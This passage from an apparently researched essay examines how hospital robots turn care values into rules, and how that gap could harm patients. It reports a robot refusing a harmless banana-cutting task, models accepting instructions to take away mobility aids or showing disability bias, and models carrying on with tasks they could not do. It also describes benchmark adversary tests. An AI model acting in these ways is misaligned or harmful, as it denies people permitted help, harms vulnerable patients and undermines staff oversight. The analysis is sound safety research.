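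A more practical concern is that the heart-rate scale seems to use figures for exercise. For a 40-year-old, 90 to 153 beats a minute counts as medium, and only rates above 180 count as fully high. The usual estimate of maximum heart rate at that age is 180 (220 minus 40), and 90 and 153 are 50% and 85% of it. A patient lying in bed with her heart racing at 140 would therefore be rated medium.

Better ranges would correct that error, but the four measurements would still be a proxy for distress. An infection can raise a calm patient's temperature and heart rate, and medication can keep a frightened patient's heart rate down. The logic then treats "highly distressed" as either true or false, whatever the score. A rule checker can prove that the robot will respond correctly to that value, but it can't determine whether a nurse would have agreed with it.

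### Does the detector agree with a nurse?

A hospital could measure this directly. Nurses would judge whether each patient was highly distressed without seeing the software's score, and researchers would then compare the two. In an invented study of 200 undressed patients who ask for open curtains, the results might be:

| | Nurse: highly distressed | Nurse: not highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector: highly distressed** | 8 | 12 |
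| **Detector: not highly distressed** | 12 | 168 |

The detector matches the nurses' assessments for 176 patients, or 88%. A detector that never reported distress would match them for 180, or 90%, because most patients are not highly distressed.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this. The nurses and the detector each classify 10% of the patients as highly distressed. If their classifications were independent, they would still agree on 82% of patients by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, here (88 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

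The two kinds of error should also be reported separately, because they harm patients differently. In this example, the robot would leave 12 highly distressed patients behind closed curtains and open the curtains on 12 undressed patients who were not highly distressed.

At least two nurses should judge each patient independently, to show whether staff agree on what "highly distressed" means. Patients who can speak should also rate their own distress, since nurses can misjudge it too. The study would need enough patients who have dementia or a fever, or who take heart medication, to show whether the detector fails more often for them than for other patients.

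None of the SLEEC studies described above reports a comparison of this kind. De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately left out perception, and Assadi and Inverardi describe a method with a single example. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to infer a user's state and intentions accurately, but they discuss this mainly as a matter of computing power. Researchers who build detectors for pain or agitation may have made similar comparisons, though a good result for pain would not validate a score for distress. The study could be done without a robot, because hospitals already record the four measurements that the score uses. Hospitals could begin by asking nurses for their judgement each time they take these measurements.

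## Whether judgement can be written down or learned

Even a detector that matched nurses' judgements of distress would define only one term in one rule. Before opening the curtains, a nurse might still ask what had upset the patient, or who could see in through the window. An engineer could add both conditions to the rule, but someone would then have to decide what counts as upset and who counts as able to see in. Some philosophers think that every added condition will need further interpretation, and that no set of rules can close the semantic gap.

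### The argument against any set of rules

Their argument has four steps:

1. Applying a care value takes judgement about the particular case.
2. A rule does not settle how to apply it to a particular case.
3. A second rule about how to apply the first has the same problem, and so does a third.
4. However many rules engineers write, therefore, a robot will misread some cases.

The philosopher John McDowell defended the first step in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He describes kindness as something like a perceptual ability, a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires. If a kind person wrote down her idea of kindness as a code, however carefully, she would eventually meet a case in which following the code mechanically seemed wrong to her. This would happen because the code never fully captured her idea of kindness, not because she had changed her mind about it.

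The second and third steps come from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add two. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and thinks he is going on in the same way. His teacher can explain the rule again, but he can misunderstand the explanation too. Badea and Artus (2021) apply this to machines in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*. They argue that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of possible interpretations, including some that people would reject. For example, a robot whose goal is to reduce how often patients ring for a nurse could move their call bells out of reach.

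A ban on moving call bells would prevent that, but Badea and Artus doubt that anyone can think of every such ban in advance. People sometimes learn what they value only when they are about to lose it. Badea and Artus give the example of the "flying wedge" in early American football, in which a whole team linked arms and charged down the pitch in front of the ball carrier. No rule forbade it, and the rules had never mentioned skill or flair, but officials outlawed it because it was dangerous and made the game dull.

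The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held a milder view. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that rules have an "open texture", meaning they have both clear and doubtful cases. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. A rule that keeps robots out of a room during "personal care" clearly covers a bed bath, but a nurse and an engineer might disagree about whether it covers combing someone's hair. Hart thought most cases are clear, and that lawmakers are often wise to leave the doubtful ones for later because they cannot foresee them.

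### How far the argument reaches

The first step fits the nurse in the corridor, who would stop the robot for one patient and let another finish his walk. It fits less well with tasks that take little judgement, such as checking the name on a medicine against the name on a wristband, which a scanner may do more reliably than a tired nurse.

The second step is ambiguous. A robot with a half-metre threshold has nothing to interpret, since the same measurement always leads to the same movement. The robot that drove past the man at the rail applied its rule exactly, but the threshold did not establish whether half a metre was attentive, which is a different problem from misinterpretation. Badea and Artus are mainly concerned with machines that find new ways to reach a goal, which a robot with fixed thresholds cannot do. Wittgenstein himself rejected the idea that following a rule always means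 choosing an interpretation, pointing out that people with the usual training mostly just go on correctly.

The fourth step does not follow from the others. Even if rules cannot guarantee that a robot will act correctly, the robot might still do so in every case it meets, especially if it only moves linen through an empty basement at night. McDowell's claim that hard cases are bound to turn up gives this step better support. But a hospital has to know how often hard cases turn up and how much harm they do, which it cannot learn from philosophy.

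Hospitals already rely on rules for decisions about very ill people. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which turns routine measurements into points. A patient who breathes 22 times a minute, has a pulse of 112 and a temperature of 38.5°C, and is otherwise normal scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, enough to require an urgent review. The score can prompt a doctor to see a patient whom a busy nurse had thought was fine, even though it doesn't capture what it means to be worried about a patient.

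Some rules of this kind have measured benefits, though the evidence is mixed. A 2009 study led by Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande tested the World Health Organization's surgical checklist in eight hospitals. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared outcomes before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist, so other changes may explain part of the fall. A later study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant reduction in deaths.

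These examples suggest that rules can be useful in care, but they do not show that a robot could manage with rules alone. People who use a surgical checklist already know what surgery is for, and they can ignore an item that makes no sense for their patient. A nurse can also call a doctor about a patient who "doesn't look right", even if his score is only 2. When a robot applies the same score, nobody will do this unless its designers arrange for it.

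Staff misapply care values too. Klaver and Baart saw carers turn from a crying patient to something they could fix, which was a failure of attentiveness. A robot's mistakes should therefore be compared with those of the staff who would otherwise do the same task. If the robot makes fewer, its incomplete rules are a poor reason to reject it. The kinds of mistake also matter, because a bad rule affects everyone the robot passes, whereas one nurse's lapse affects one patient.

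The argument also seems to apply to people. A student nurse learns from a finite number of instructions and examples. If these cannot determine what to do in new cases, nurses should be unable to learn attentiveness either, yet they do learn it. A defender could plausibly answer that nurses also know from their own lives what pain and fear are like, but this claim about the difference between people and machines needs its own evidence.

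### Knowing when to hand over

A rule does not have to cover every case if the robot recognises the cases it does not cover and calls a person. The corridor robot could stop and alert a nurse whenever it met someone walking slowly beside a rail, without knowing whether he wanted help or to be left alone.

The condition for calling is also a rule, so in theory it has the same problem. In practice, engineers can make it broad, because an unnecessary call usually does much less harm than a fall. Suppose the robot passes 300 people a day, and its ordinary rule is wrong for six of them, all of whom walk slowly. If it calls a nurse for everyone who walks slowly, and 44 other people do too, it will call 50 times a day. This protects all six patients as long as the nurses keep responding, but experience with bed alarms suggests they may not.

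A narrower condition would save nurses' time, but the robot would need to recognise its own limits more reliably. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and increasingly plan robots' actions, have done poorly at this. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether software agents hold back when they should not act, cites earlier research in which leading models scored only 37–45% at recognising tasks they could not solve. Those models worked with software tools, and newer ones may do better, but a ward robot with a similar weakness would often carry on when it should have called someone.

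### A principle learned from ethicists

Engineers can also try to avoid writing the rules themselves. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson developed GenEth, a program that works out an ethical principle from cases on which ethicists agree. They published the fullest account of it in 2018. In one of their examples, a robot reminds a patient to take his medicine and he refuses. The robot can report the refusal to whoever oversees his care, which might prevent harm, or respect his decision and say nothing.

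People score how far each possible action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The program compares two actions by subtracting one's scores from the other's. To find a principle that picks the action the ethicists preferred in every case, it starts with a very general one and narrows it until it no longer approves any action they rejected.

Two invented cases show how this works. The numbers are the scores for reporting minus the scores for staying silent:

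| The patient refuses | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy | Ethicists' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A painkiller for a mild ache | 0 | −2 | Stay silent |
| An antibiotic for a serious infection | +2 | −2 | Report |

"Report if the difference in harm is at least 1" and "report if the difference in harm is at least 2" both fit the two cases. The program needs a third case, with a difference of exactly 1, to choose between them. Wittgenstein's pupil had the same problem, since his examples up to 1,000 fitted more than one way of continuing. More cases narrow the choice. An advantage of the resulting principle is that a nurse can read it and object to it.

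When the Andersons tested GenEth's principles on 28 questions, five ethicists agreed with the program's answers about 88% of the time. This is a good result for a program that learned from few examples. But the ethicists judged cases that someone had already described in terms of duties, so learning had moved the semantic gap from the rule to the description of the case. If the patient refused the antibiotic because the last dose had made him vomit, the program could take this into account only if a person had noticed it and changed the scores.

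The Andersons and Vincent Berenz later applied the approach to an eldercare robot, in simulation and on a physical machine. Other researchers borrowed the medication dilemma and looked for ways to adapt a robot to local expectations.

### A robot with adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, accept that virtue is "imprecise and uncodifiable" and try to combine rules with learned judgement. In their simulation, a resident postpones a reminder, then acknowledges it but does not take the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker elsewhere, record it for later review, or remind the resident again. Its software chooses in four steps:

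1. It checks each action against two fixed rules. The robot must not disobey the resident, and it must report a medicine that he acknowledged but did not take.
2. It estimates how each action affects the resident's autonomy and wellbeing.
3. It finds the most similar cases in a collection judged by an eldercare practitioner with more than ten years' experience.
4. It allows the robot to break a rule only if those cases support doing so and the action fits the robot's "character".

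The character consists of three settings: how much the robot favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. A care home could therefore adjust the robot without rewriting its rules.

The settings still depend on numbers that somebody chose. Reporting the resident to the care worker scores −0.7 for autonomy, and each follow-up reminder scores −0.1 multiplied by the number of reminders so far. The seventh reminder is therefore treated as being as intrusive as a report. A resident who hates being nagged might set that point at two reminders.

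Ramanayake and Nallur tested robots with four different characters in six cases. The medicine was of low, medium or high importance, and the resident had missed either no doses or two. In the three most serious cases, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as the resident broke his word. The robots differed most when the resident had missed two doses of a medicine of low importance, such as a painkiller. The practitioner would have recorded the incident. One robot did so after another reminder, one alerted the care worker at once, and two kept reminding the resident. One of those two had a character that strongly favoured autonomy but accepted very little risk, so a setting meant to protect the resident's independence led to continual reminders.

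Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. These ratings are weaker support than they seem, because the ethicists had to take each robot's character, rules and expert advice into account. One ethicist expected the robots that favoured autonomy to override the expert, even when the resident had already missed two doses of a medicine such as a blood-pressure drug. That ethicist seems to have been judging partly whether the robot followed its settings, which is different from judging whether the resident received good care.

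The collection of cases has one advantage over a fixed rule, which is that staff can trace a bad decision to the cases behind it and change them. But the cases contain one practitioner's judgement, and a colleague with different experience might have produced a robot that behaves differently. No resident judged any of the cases. None of the robot's three options is to ask the resident why he has not taken the medicine. A nurse would probably have asked this first and might have learned that the tablets were too big to swallow.

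Ramanayake and Nallur describe their system as deliberately simplified and not meant for real use. Language models have since changed what researchers attempt, because a robot using one can work with cases nobody has scored and could in principle ask the resident that question.

### Rules in plain English

In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall this complaint and show that it no longer holds. Their team at Google DeepMind gives a language model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that it reads before each decision. Most of the rules come from the models themselves:

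1. One model looks at a photograph from a robot's surroundings and suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The first model describes a situation, proposes good and bad instructions for it, and writes rules against the bad ones.
4. Software combines thousands of such rules into a constitution.
5. A model looks for a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats this.

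The last step puts the philosophers' argument into practice. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the model adds that the robot should minimise harm. That raises the question of what counts as harm, and the process continues.

Sermanet and colleagues measured the results with ASIMOV, a set of test questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. They built it from images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas, and counted how often the model agreed with human judges. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which the model had to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. This shows how much of the guidance comes from the written rules. Selected results for Gemini 1.5 Pro were:

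| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% is an average that includes the adversary version. In normal use, the longest constitution raised agreement by only about four points, from 83.6% to 87.7%. This comparison is also uneven, because the model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

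The short "Good Person" constitution relies on the model's own idea of goodness. In normal use it did at least as well as a rulebook of 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. This fits McDowell's view, since most of the useful judgement seems to have come from the model and not from the written rules. The long rulebook helped much more when the model's judgement was corrupted, so a hospital might want detailed rules as protection against a faulty or hacked model. However, no nurse could realistically check a rulebook that long.

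Amending brought many of the generated constitutions closer to what people meant but made Asimov's laws worse. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot also needs common sense to apply one. In a live demonstration, their system refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

### Good explanations and wrong actions

Unlike a weight in a cost function, a language model can explain its decisions. The Google DeepMind system names the rule it applied, gives a reason and suggests a safer instruction. Staff could use this to find mistakes, but the robot's action may be wrong even when the explanation is sensible.

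Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They told a model that its gripper must not touch anything hot from friction, showed it a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section, and asked it to point to items it could safely handle. The model's written reasoning correctly identified the glowing section as the part to avoid, but the model then pointed to that section. It had misread the request as asking for the dangerous items. A careful reader could have spotted this error in the first line of the reasoning, but only by comparing the reasoning with the request.

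The example comes from their work on ASIMOV-2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, in which models were also better at describing danger than acting on it. The leading models of September 2025 named the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best score for judging how an action would affect the danger was 74%. When models had to point to objects in a picture while respecting a robot's physical limits, they broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Extra training on 200 examples gave one of Google's own models the lowest violation rate in the comparison, so this weakness may shrink quickly. However, the limits mostly concerned things like weight and grip, which are far easier to define than attentiveness.

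Newer models still vary in what they refuse to do. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. Refusing an obviously violent request is a low standard for a hospital, where a harmful instruction may sound as routine as "tidy away the walking frame".

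*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested requests closer to care, including tasks in home assistance and rescue. Some models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. Models also labelled people as untrustworthy when they were described as "mute", but not when they were described as "able-bodied". A ward robot with that bias might give less weight to a request from a patient who cannot speak after a stroke. The study gives hospitals a reason to test for such bias, but it is weaker evidence that current models have it, because the models it tested are now old.

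In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that covers handing decisions over to a person. According to the company's *Evals*, it tests whether a model refuses tasks that break a robot's limits, stops the robot in an emergency, avoids tasks the robot probably cannot do, and asks a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. If a robot reliably asked for help when unsure, much of the argument against rules would no longer apply, because the robot would not have to interpret every doubtful case itself. Neither *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) nor *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) gives a figure for how often the company's new model asks when it should.

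Hansen and Xu report that the Gemini Robotics ER 2 model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. This suits a factory, but a robot that helps patients has to work close to people. *ARC* (2026) makes the related criticism that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

None of these tests measured whether a robot did what care staff meant. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no benchmark that scores whether real robots carry out what real users intend over repeated sessions. In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as the first example.

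## How the gap can cause harm on a ward

A robot can misread a care value for months without hurting anyone. Most people step around it, and nurses correct its mistakes without writing them down. The safety analysis by Burton and colleagues explains how the gap between intended and actual behaviour arises during design, and who may suffer the consequences when it causes harm.

### How a specification falls short

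Burton and colleagues trace the semantic gap to three causes. First, the place where a system works is too complex and changeable for anyone to describe fully in advance. Second, the system itself is complex, may change as it learns, and has limited information about its surroundings. Third, it takes over decisions that people used to make with judgement nobody had to write down. A porter, for example, never needed written instructions on what to do about a relative crying in the corridor.

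Their healthcare example is AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Doctors want to cure the patient. The program works towards a narrower goal:

1. It takes 48 variables from her electronic record and assigns her to one of 750 states.
2. It recommends one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.
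3. It chooses the doses that it predicts will most probably move her to a state with a better score.

The program doesn't use the patient's history or findings from a physical examination, so two people with the same 48 values get the same advice even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. Burton and colleagues warn that it might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor could see already had too much, because the record omits the fluid she loses through her skin and breath. Their explanation seems backwards, since omitting those losses would make the record overstate how much fluid she has. But an error in either direction could lead to a harmful dose.

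Testing the program is also difficult. The most direct test would be to follow its advice and compare the results with those of ordinary treatment, but bad advice could kill someone. Its developers instead used old records to estimate how patients would have fared under its advice. They had to assume that the doctors, like the program, had decided from the current numbers alone, which left out part of the judgement the program was supposed to match.

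A doctor still makes the final decision, but Burton and colleagues doubt that this is enough protection. A doctor who forms her own opinion first gains little from the program's advice, and one who simply accepts the advice has in effect let the program decide. They overlook a third option, which is for the doctor to decide first and then use the program to catch her mistakes. That might be safer, though it wouldn't save her any time.

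### Who pays for the injury

The semantic gap can widen the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because designers may not foresee behaviour that departs from what they intended. Burton and colleagues add that the semantic gap can leave an injured person without compensation, and they use English law to show how.

If a porter carelessly pushes a trolley into a patient, he commits a civil wrong (a tort). As his employer, the hospital has to compensate the patient, even if it chose and trained him well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. A robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so if a robot hits the patient, the hospital has no vicarious liability. The patient instead has to prove that the hospital itself was careless, or claim against the manufacturer.

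A hospital that followed the manual was probably not careless, and it is difficult to argue that a robot is defective if it met the official safety standards. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the product left its control, which could defeat a claim about something the robot learned on the ward.

A hospital that replaces porters with robots may therefore face fewer successful claims even if the robots injure more people. Burton and colleagues propose a law that would treat a robot as a person only for the purpose of making its user liable. This would move the cost of an injury from the patient to an organisation that can change the robot's settings or stop using it, though it would not narrow the semantic gap.

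The EU has since adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It should help people who claim against manufacturers, but it does not make a hospital liable for a robot's actions as it would be for a porter's. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI in safety-critical systems, also discusses a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025.

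### Five steps to an injury

A misread value usually needs help from circumstances before it hurts anyone. A plausible path has five steps:

1. An engineer chooses a proxy for the value.
2. Staff hear the name of the value and assume that the robot does everything they mean by it.
3. They rely on the robot and stop doing something they used to do.
4. A situation arises in which the proxy and the value require different actions.
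5. Nobody notices in time, or the person who notices cannot intervene.

The second and third steps happen among the staff, so testing the robot alone cannot reveal them. Because of these steps, a robot may become more dangerous as people get used to it. The three cases below are invented but draw on published designs and trials.

### A patient with a drip stand

*Laser-Based People Detection and Obstacle Avoidance for a Hospital Transport Robot* (Zheng, Wu and Chen, 2021) describes a robot that is 50 centimetres wide, weighs about 50 kilograms and can carry another 100. It follows a planned path and avoids obstacles by switching to a parallel lane. It chooses a lane by scoring how close the obstacles are, whether it would pass people on the right, and how far it would stray from its path. The design is meant to avoid the weaving of robots that react to each obstacle separately, because weaving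 confuses people and might provoke a dangerous reaction.

This robot can change lanes, but suppose a hospital configures a similar one under the Delft hospital guideline to hold its line, as a proxy for competence, and leave people to adapt. Ward staff hear that the robot is "safe around patients" and assume it gives way to anyone who cannot move aside. So a nurse who used to walk beside a weak patient now lets her go to the bathroom alone with her drip stand.

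The corridor is 1.8 metres wide, and the patient and her stand need 90 centimetres. If the robot drives down the middle, it leaves 65 centimetres on each side. If it kept to one wall, it would leave 1.3 metres on the other side, which would be plenty.

The patient could go back to a doorway four metres behind her. She walks at 0.4 metres per second, so this takes ten seconds. The robot drives at 0.8 metres per second and gains 0.4 metres on her every second. If she turns back when the robot is ten metres away, she reaches the doorway well before the 25 seconds it would need to catch up. But if she expects the robot to stop and waits until it is three metres away, it catches up after 7.5 seconds, when she is still a metre short of the doorway.

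A working sensor would probably stop the robot before it touched her. She could still fall or pull the needle out of her arm while swinging the stand round in a hurry. The robot's log would then show a successful stop and no collision.

Zheng and colleagues label each laser point as a person or not a person and add a penalty around the points that belong to people. If the pole of a patient's drip stand is some way from her body, it might be labelled as an object and get no penalty, even though a nurse would treat the pole, the tube and the arm as connected.

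### A robot that freezes in the corridor

An engineer might try to prevent that accident by making the robot stop whenever someone comes within a metre. This rule is also a proxy, this time for attentiveness. It would protect the patient with the drip stand much better, but it works poorly when people need the robot to move.

In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a study in which people without technical training helped design healthcare robots, one participant recalled that emergency department aisles narrow as trolleys line the walls, and another had seen nurses walking sideways. A robot that stops near people is therefore most likely to get stuck when the aisles are narrowest.

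Suppose trolleys leave 1.4 metres of free corridor and the robot, half a metre wide, stops in the middle, leaving 45 centimetres on each side. A team arrives with a resuscitation cart 60 centimetres wide and can't get past. A nurse tries to push the robot aside, but the rule keeps its brakes on because she is within a metre of it. She needs 40 seconds to find the release. As a result, the patient receives a shock to restart his heart 140 seconds after the heart stopped, instead of 100.

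In a 2008 study of American hospitals by Paul Chan and colleagues, about 39% of patients who received a defibrillator shock within two minutes survived to leave hospital, compared with 22% of those who waited longer. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

Robots do get stuck in this way. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) tested a robot in corridor scenarios, including one modelled on departments that treat patients in the hallway. In a wide, empty corridor with open rooms along one side where it could wait, the robot usually let a person pass without a collision, but it also got into conflicts that it could have prevented by anticipating them. *Robot deployment in long-term care* describes a robot that set the pace for physiotherapy walks over 30 days. Staff complained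 most often about its navigation. On rare occasions it stopped and could not continue even after several minutes, once because an added computer had lost power.

Better rules cannot help a robot that has no power, so somebody has to be able to release its brakes by hand. Engineers also need to question whether stopping is always safe. Burton and colleagues mention pulling over to the side of the road as a safe response for a driverless car in a confusing situation, but a crowded hospital corridor may have no space for a robot to do the same.

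### An "all clear" on the night round

The third case depends more on what staff stop doing than on how the robot moves. *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of Florence, a humanoid robot, in a general medicine ward in Singapore. Florence recognised patients by their faces, delivered medicine and small items, and measured blood oxygen, blood pressure and temperature. Of these tasks, the nurses thought the measurements had the most potential to help them.

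One nurse explained the appeal of a robot: "if we know someone (robot) is watching we can really focus on work". Her hope was reasonable, since nurses on the ward did not dare take breaks for fear of leaving patients unsafe. But a robot that takes three measurements does not watch a patient the way a nurse does.

Suppose a similar robot shows "all clear" when all three readings are normal. Over a month of night rounds, ten patients begin to deteriorate. Six have abnormal readings. The other four have normal readings but show other signs, such as new confusion or blood under a dressing. The results might be:

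| Who checks | Found among the six with abnormal readings | Found among the four with normal readings | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse only | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Robot only | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The robot improves care if the nurse still makes her round and worsens it if she does not. It would score perfectly on a test of its readings in either case. In *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*, a nurse similarly worried that if a robot turned patients in bed, the nurse would not see a patient's wound and the robot could not report it.

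Florence's trial also showed that taking a measurement can put a patient at physical risk. About 60% of patients had trouble fitting a finger into the sensor, because they placed it wrongly or struggled to lean far enough forward. A nurse warned that a patient prone to falls might fall while reaching for the robot. Most patients (87%) considered Florence safe, but the trial excluded anyone with a physical or cognitive impairment, so the people most likely to fall did not try it.

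### What has happened so far

Reports from hospitals describe disruption and near misses more often than injuries. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* cites a nurse who was taking a patient from the recovery room when a robot controlling the lift left them both in the basement, where they had to wait until it had finished. This resembles the lift incident at MultiCare. In Singapore, a nurse stepped in front of Florence to test it, and the robot braked suddenly and tipped a little. She worried about what would happen if a colleague came running out of a side bay.

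Staff also find workarounds for problems with robots. In *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, a supervisor described a family who tried to drive a robot while staff were coming the other way, and concluded that it was "better to have it stationary". Keeping the robot stationary removes the risk of a collision, but also much of the reason for having a mobile robot. If nobody records why it is parked, the manufacturer may see only that staff rarely use it.

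Better evidence of injury comes from outside hospitals. KJZZ's *Lawsuit claims ASU employee was struck injured by a food delivery robot* (2026) cites a police report saying that a Starship robot knocked down a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University in 2023 and struck her several times. She has sued, and a jury may decide who is liable. Arizona gives such robots the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians and requires their operators to carry insurance. CBS News' *Ambulance collides with food delivery robot in Hollywood, no injuries reported* (2026) describes a January 2026 collision with an ambulance carrying a patient, after which a second ambulance had to complete the journey. Neither report establishes that a misread value caused either collision.

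Regulators' databases are a limited source on hospital robot accidents, despite their size. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports about medical devices, and Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues used them to count 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries linked to surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. A robot that only carries linen is not normally a medical device, so its accidents may never reach that database, and a lack of reports there would not show that delivery robots are safe.

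The OECD's monitor also lists hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. One entry, *Critical Vulnerabilities in Hospital Robots Expose Patient Safety and Privacy Risks* (2022), describes five security flaws in the TUG delivery robot that could have let attackers disrupt medicine deliveries. *Robotic-Assisted Solutions for Invasive Cardiology, Cardiac Surgery and Routine On-Ward Tasks*, a review, gives their severity as 7.6 to 9.8 out of 10 and reports that the manufacturer's robots had received fixes by April 2022. The flaws were serious, but they concern security and would exist even if every rule in the robot expressed its value perfectly.

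None of these reports describes a robot injuring a hospital patient because its rules misrepresented a care value, so the three cases above are inferred risks. The shortage of documented harm may mean that slow, closely supervised robots seldom hurt anyone. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* reports that staff who were asked directly about collisions and falls described no adverse events caused by the robot. But researchers rarely check this carefully, and a nurse who steadies a stumbling patient probably won't record it.

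More people are being exposed to this risk as hospitals add robots. According to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, NEURA Robotics launched a robot on 30 September 2026 that moves empty hospital beds, while other hospitals have added robots for specimens, medicine and equipment. A robot moving a bed takes up much more of a corridor than one carrying a box of medicine, so experience with small robots may not be a good guide to its risks.

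### What the safety rules require

The rules that apply depend largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for. A robot that carries linen is usually a machine in law. One that measures blood pressure to monitor a patient is probably a medical device as well, even if the two robots have the same wheels and navigation software.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The manufacturer has to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep collecting information after sale. It also has to consider misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. A nurse who skips her round because a screen shows "all clear" seems to qualify, so the standard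 can cover the third step on the path to injury if the manufacturer thinks of it.

The main standard for medical electrical equipment, IEC 60601-1, covers dangers such as electric shock and moving parts. It also requires "essential performance", meaning that a clinical function must not deteriorate enough to create an unacceptable risk. For a robot like Florence, this requirement might limit errors in blood pressure readings, but it would not specify whether a normal reading justifies leaving the patient alone.

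ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that are not medical devices. The 2014 edition covers hazards such as collisions, instability and control system failures. ISO has been working on a revision that widens the scope to service robots generally, which would fit delivery robots better. Until a hospital knows which edition a manufacturer used, it can learn little from a certificate that mentions ISO 13482 about whether anyone considered a crowded ward.

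From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive and applies directly in member states. It will cover most delivery robots that enter the EU market. Designers will have to prevent injury and consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine. The regulation also calls for machines that adapt their own behaviour and act with some autonomy to respond appropriately to people and communicate their planned actions clearly to operators. These requirements come close to responsiveness and legible motion. However, operators are the people who work with the machine, so the communication requirement does not cover the patient with the drip stand.

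The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, and override them. Developers must also examine their data for bias. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

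Not every ward robot is high-risk. A medical robot can be high-risk if AI is part of its safety or medical function and an outside body has to assess it. Whether a delivery robot is high-risk depends on what its AI controls, what assessment it needs, and how the amended Act fits with machinery law.

| Rule | Ward robots it may cover | Care values it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
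| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | Competence | A missed need that causes no injury |
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical medical devices | Competence | Whether the measurement was enough |
| ISO 13482 | Care robots that are not medical devices | Competence | Trust and particular needs |
| Machinery Regulation | Most delivery robots in the EU | Competence, part of responsiveness | Whether the patient accepted the help |
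| AI Act | High-risk systems only | Parts of justice and responsibility | Who takes on the need |

The third column doesn't include attentiveness. The rules require a manufacturer to address attentiveness only when failing to notice something would injure someone or violate a right. A robot that passes a frightened man slowly and at an approved distance could satisfy all the rules.

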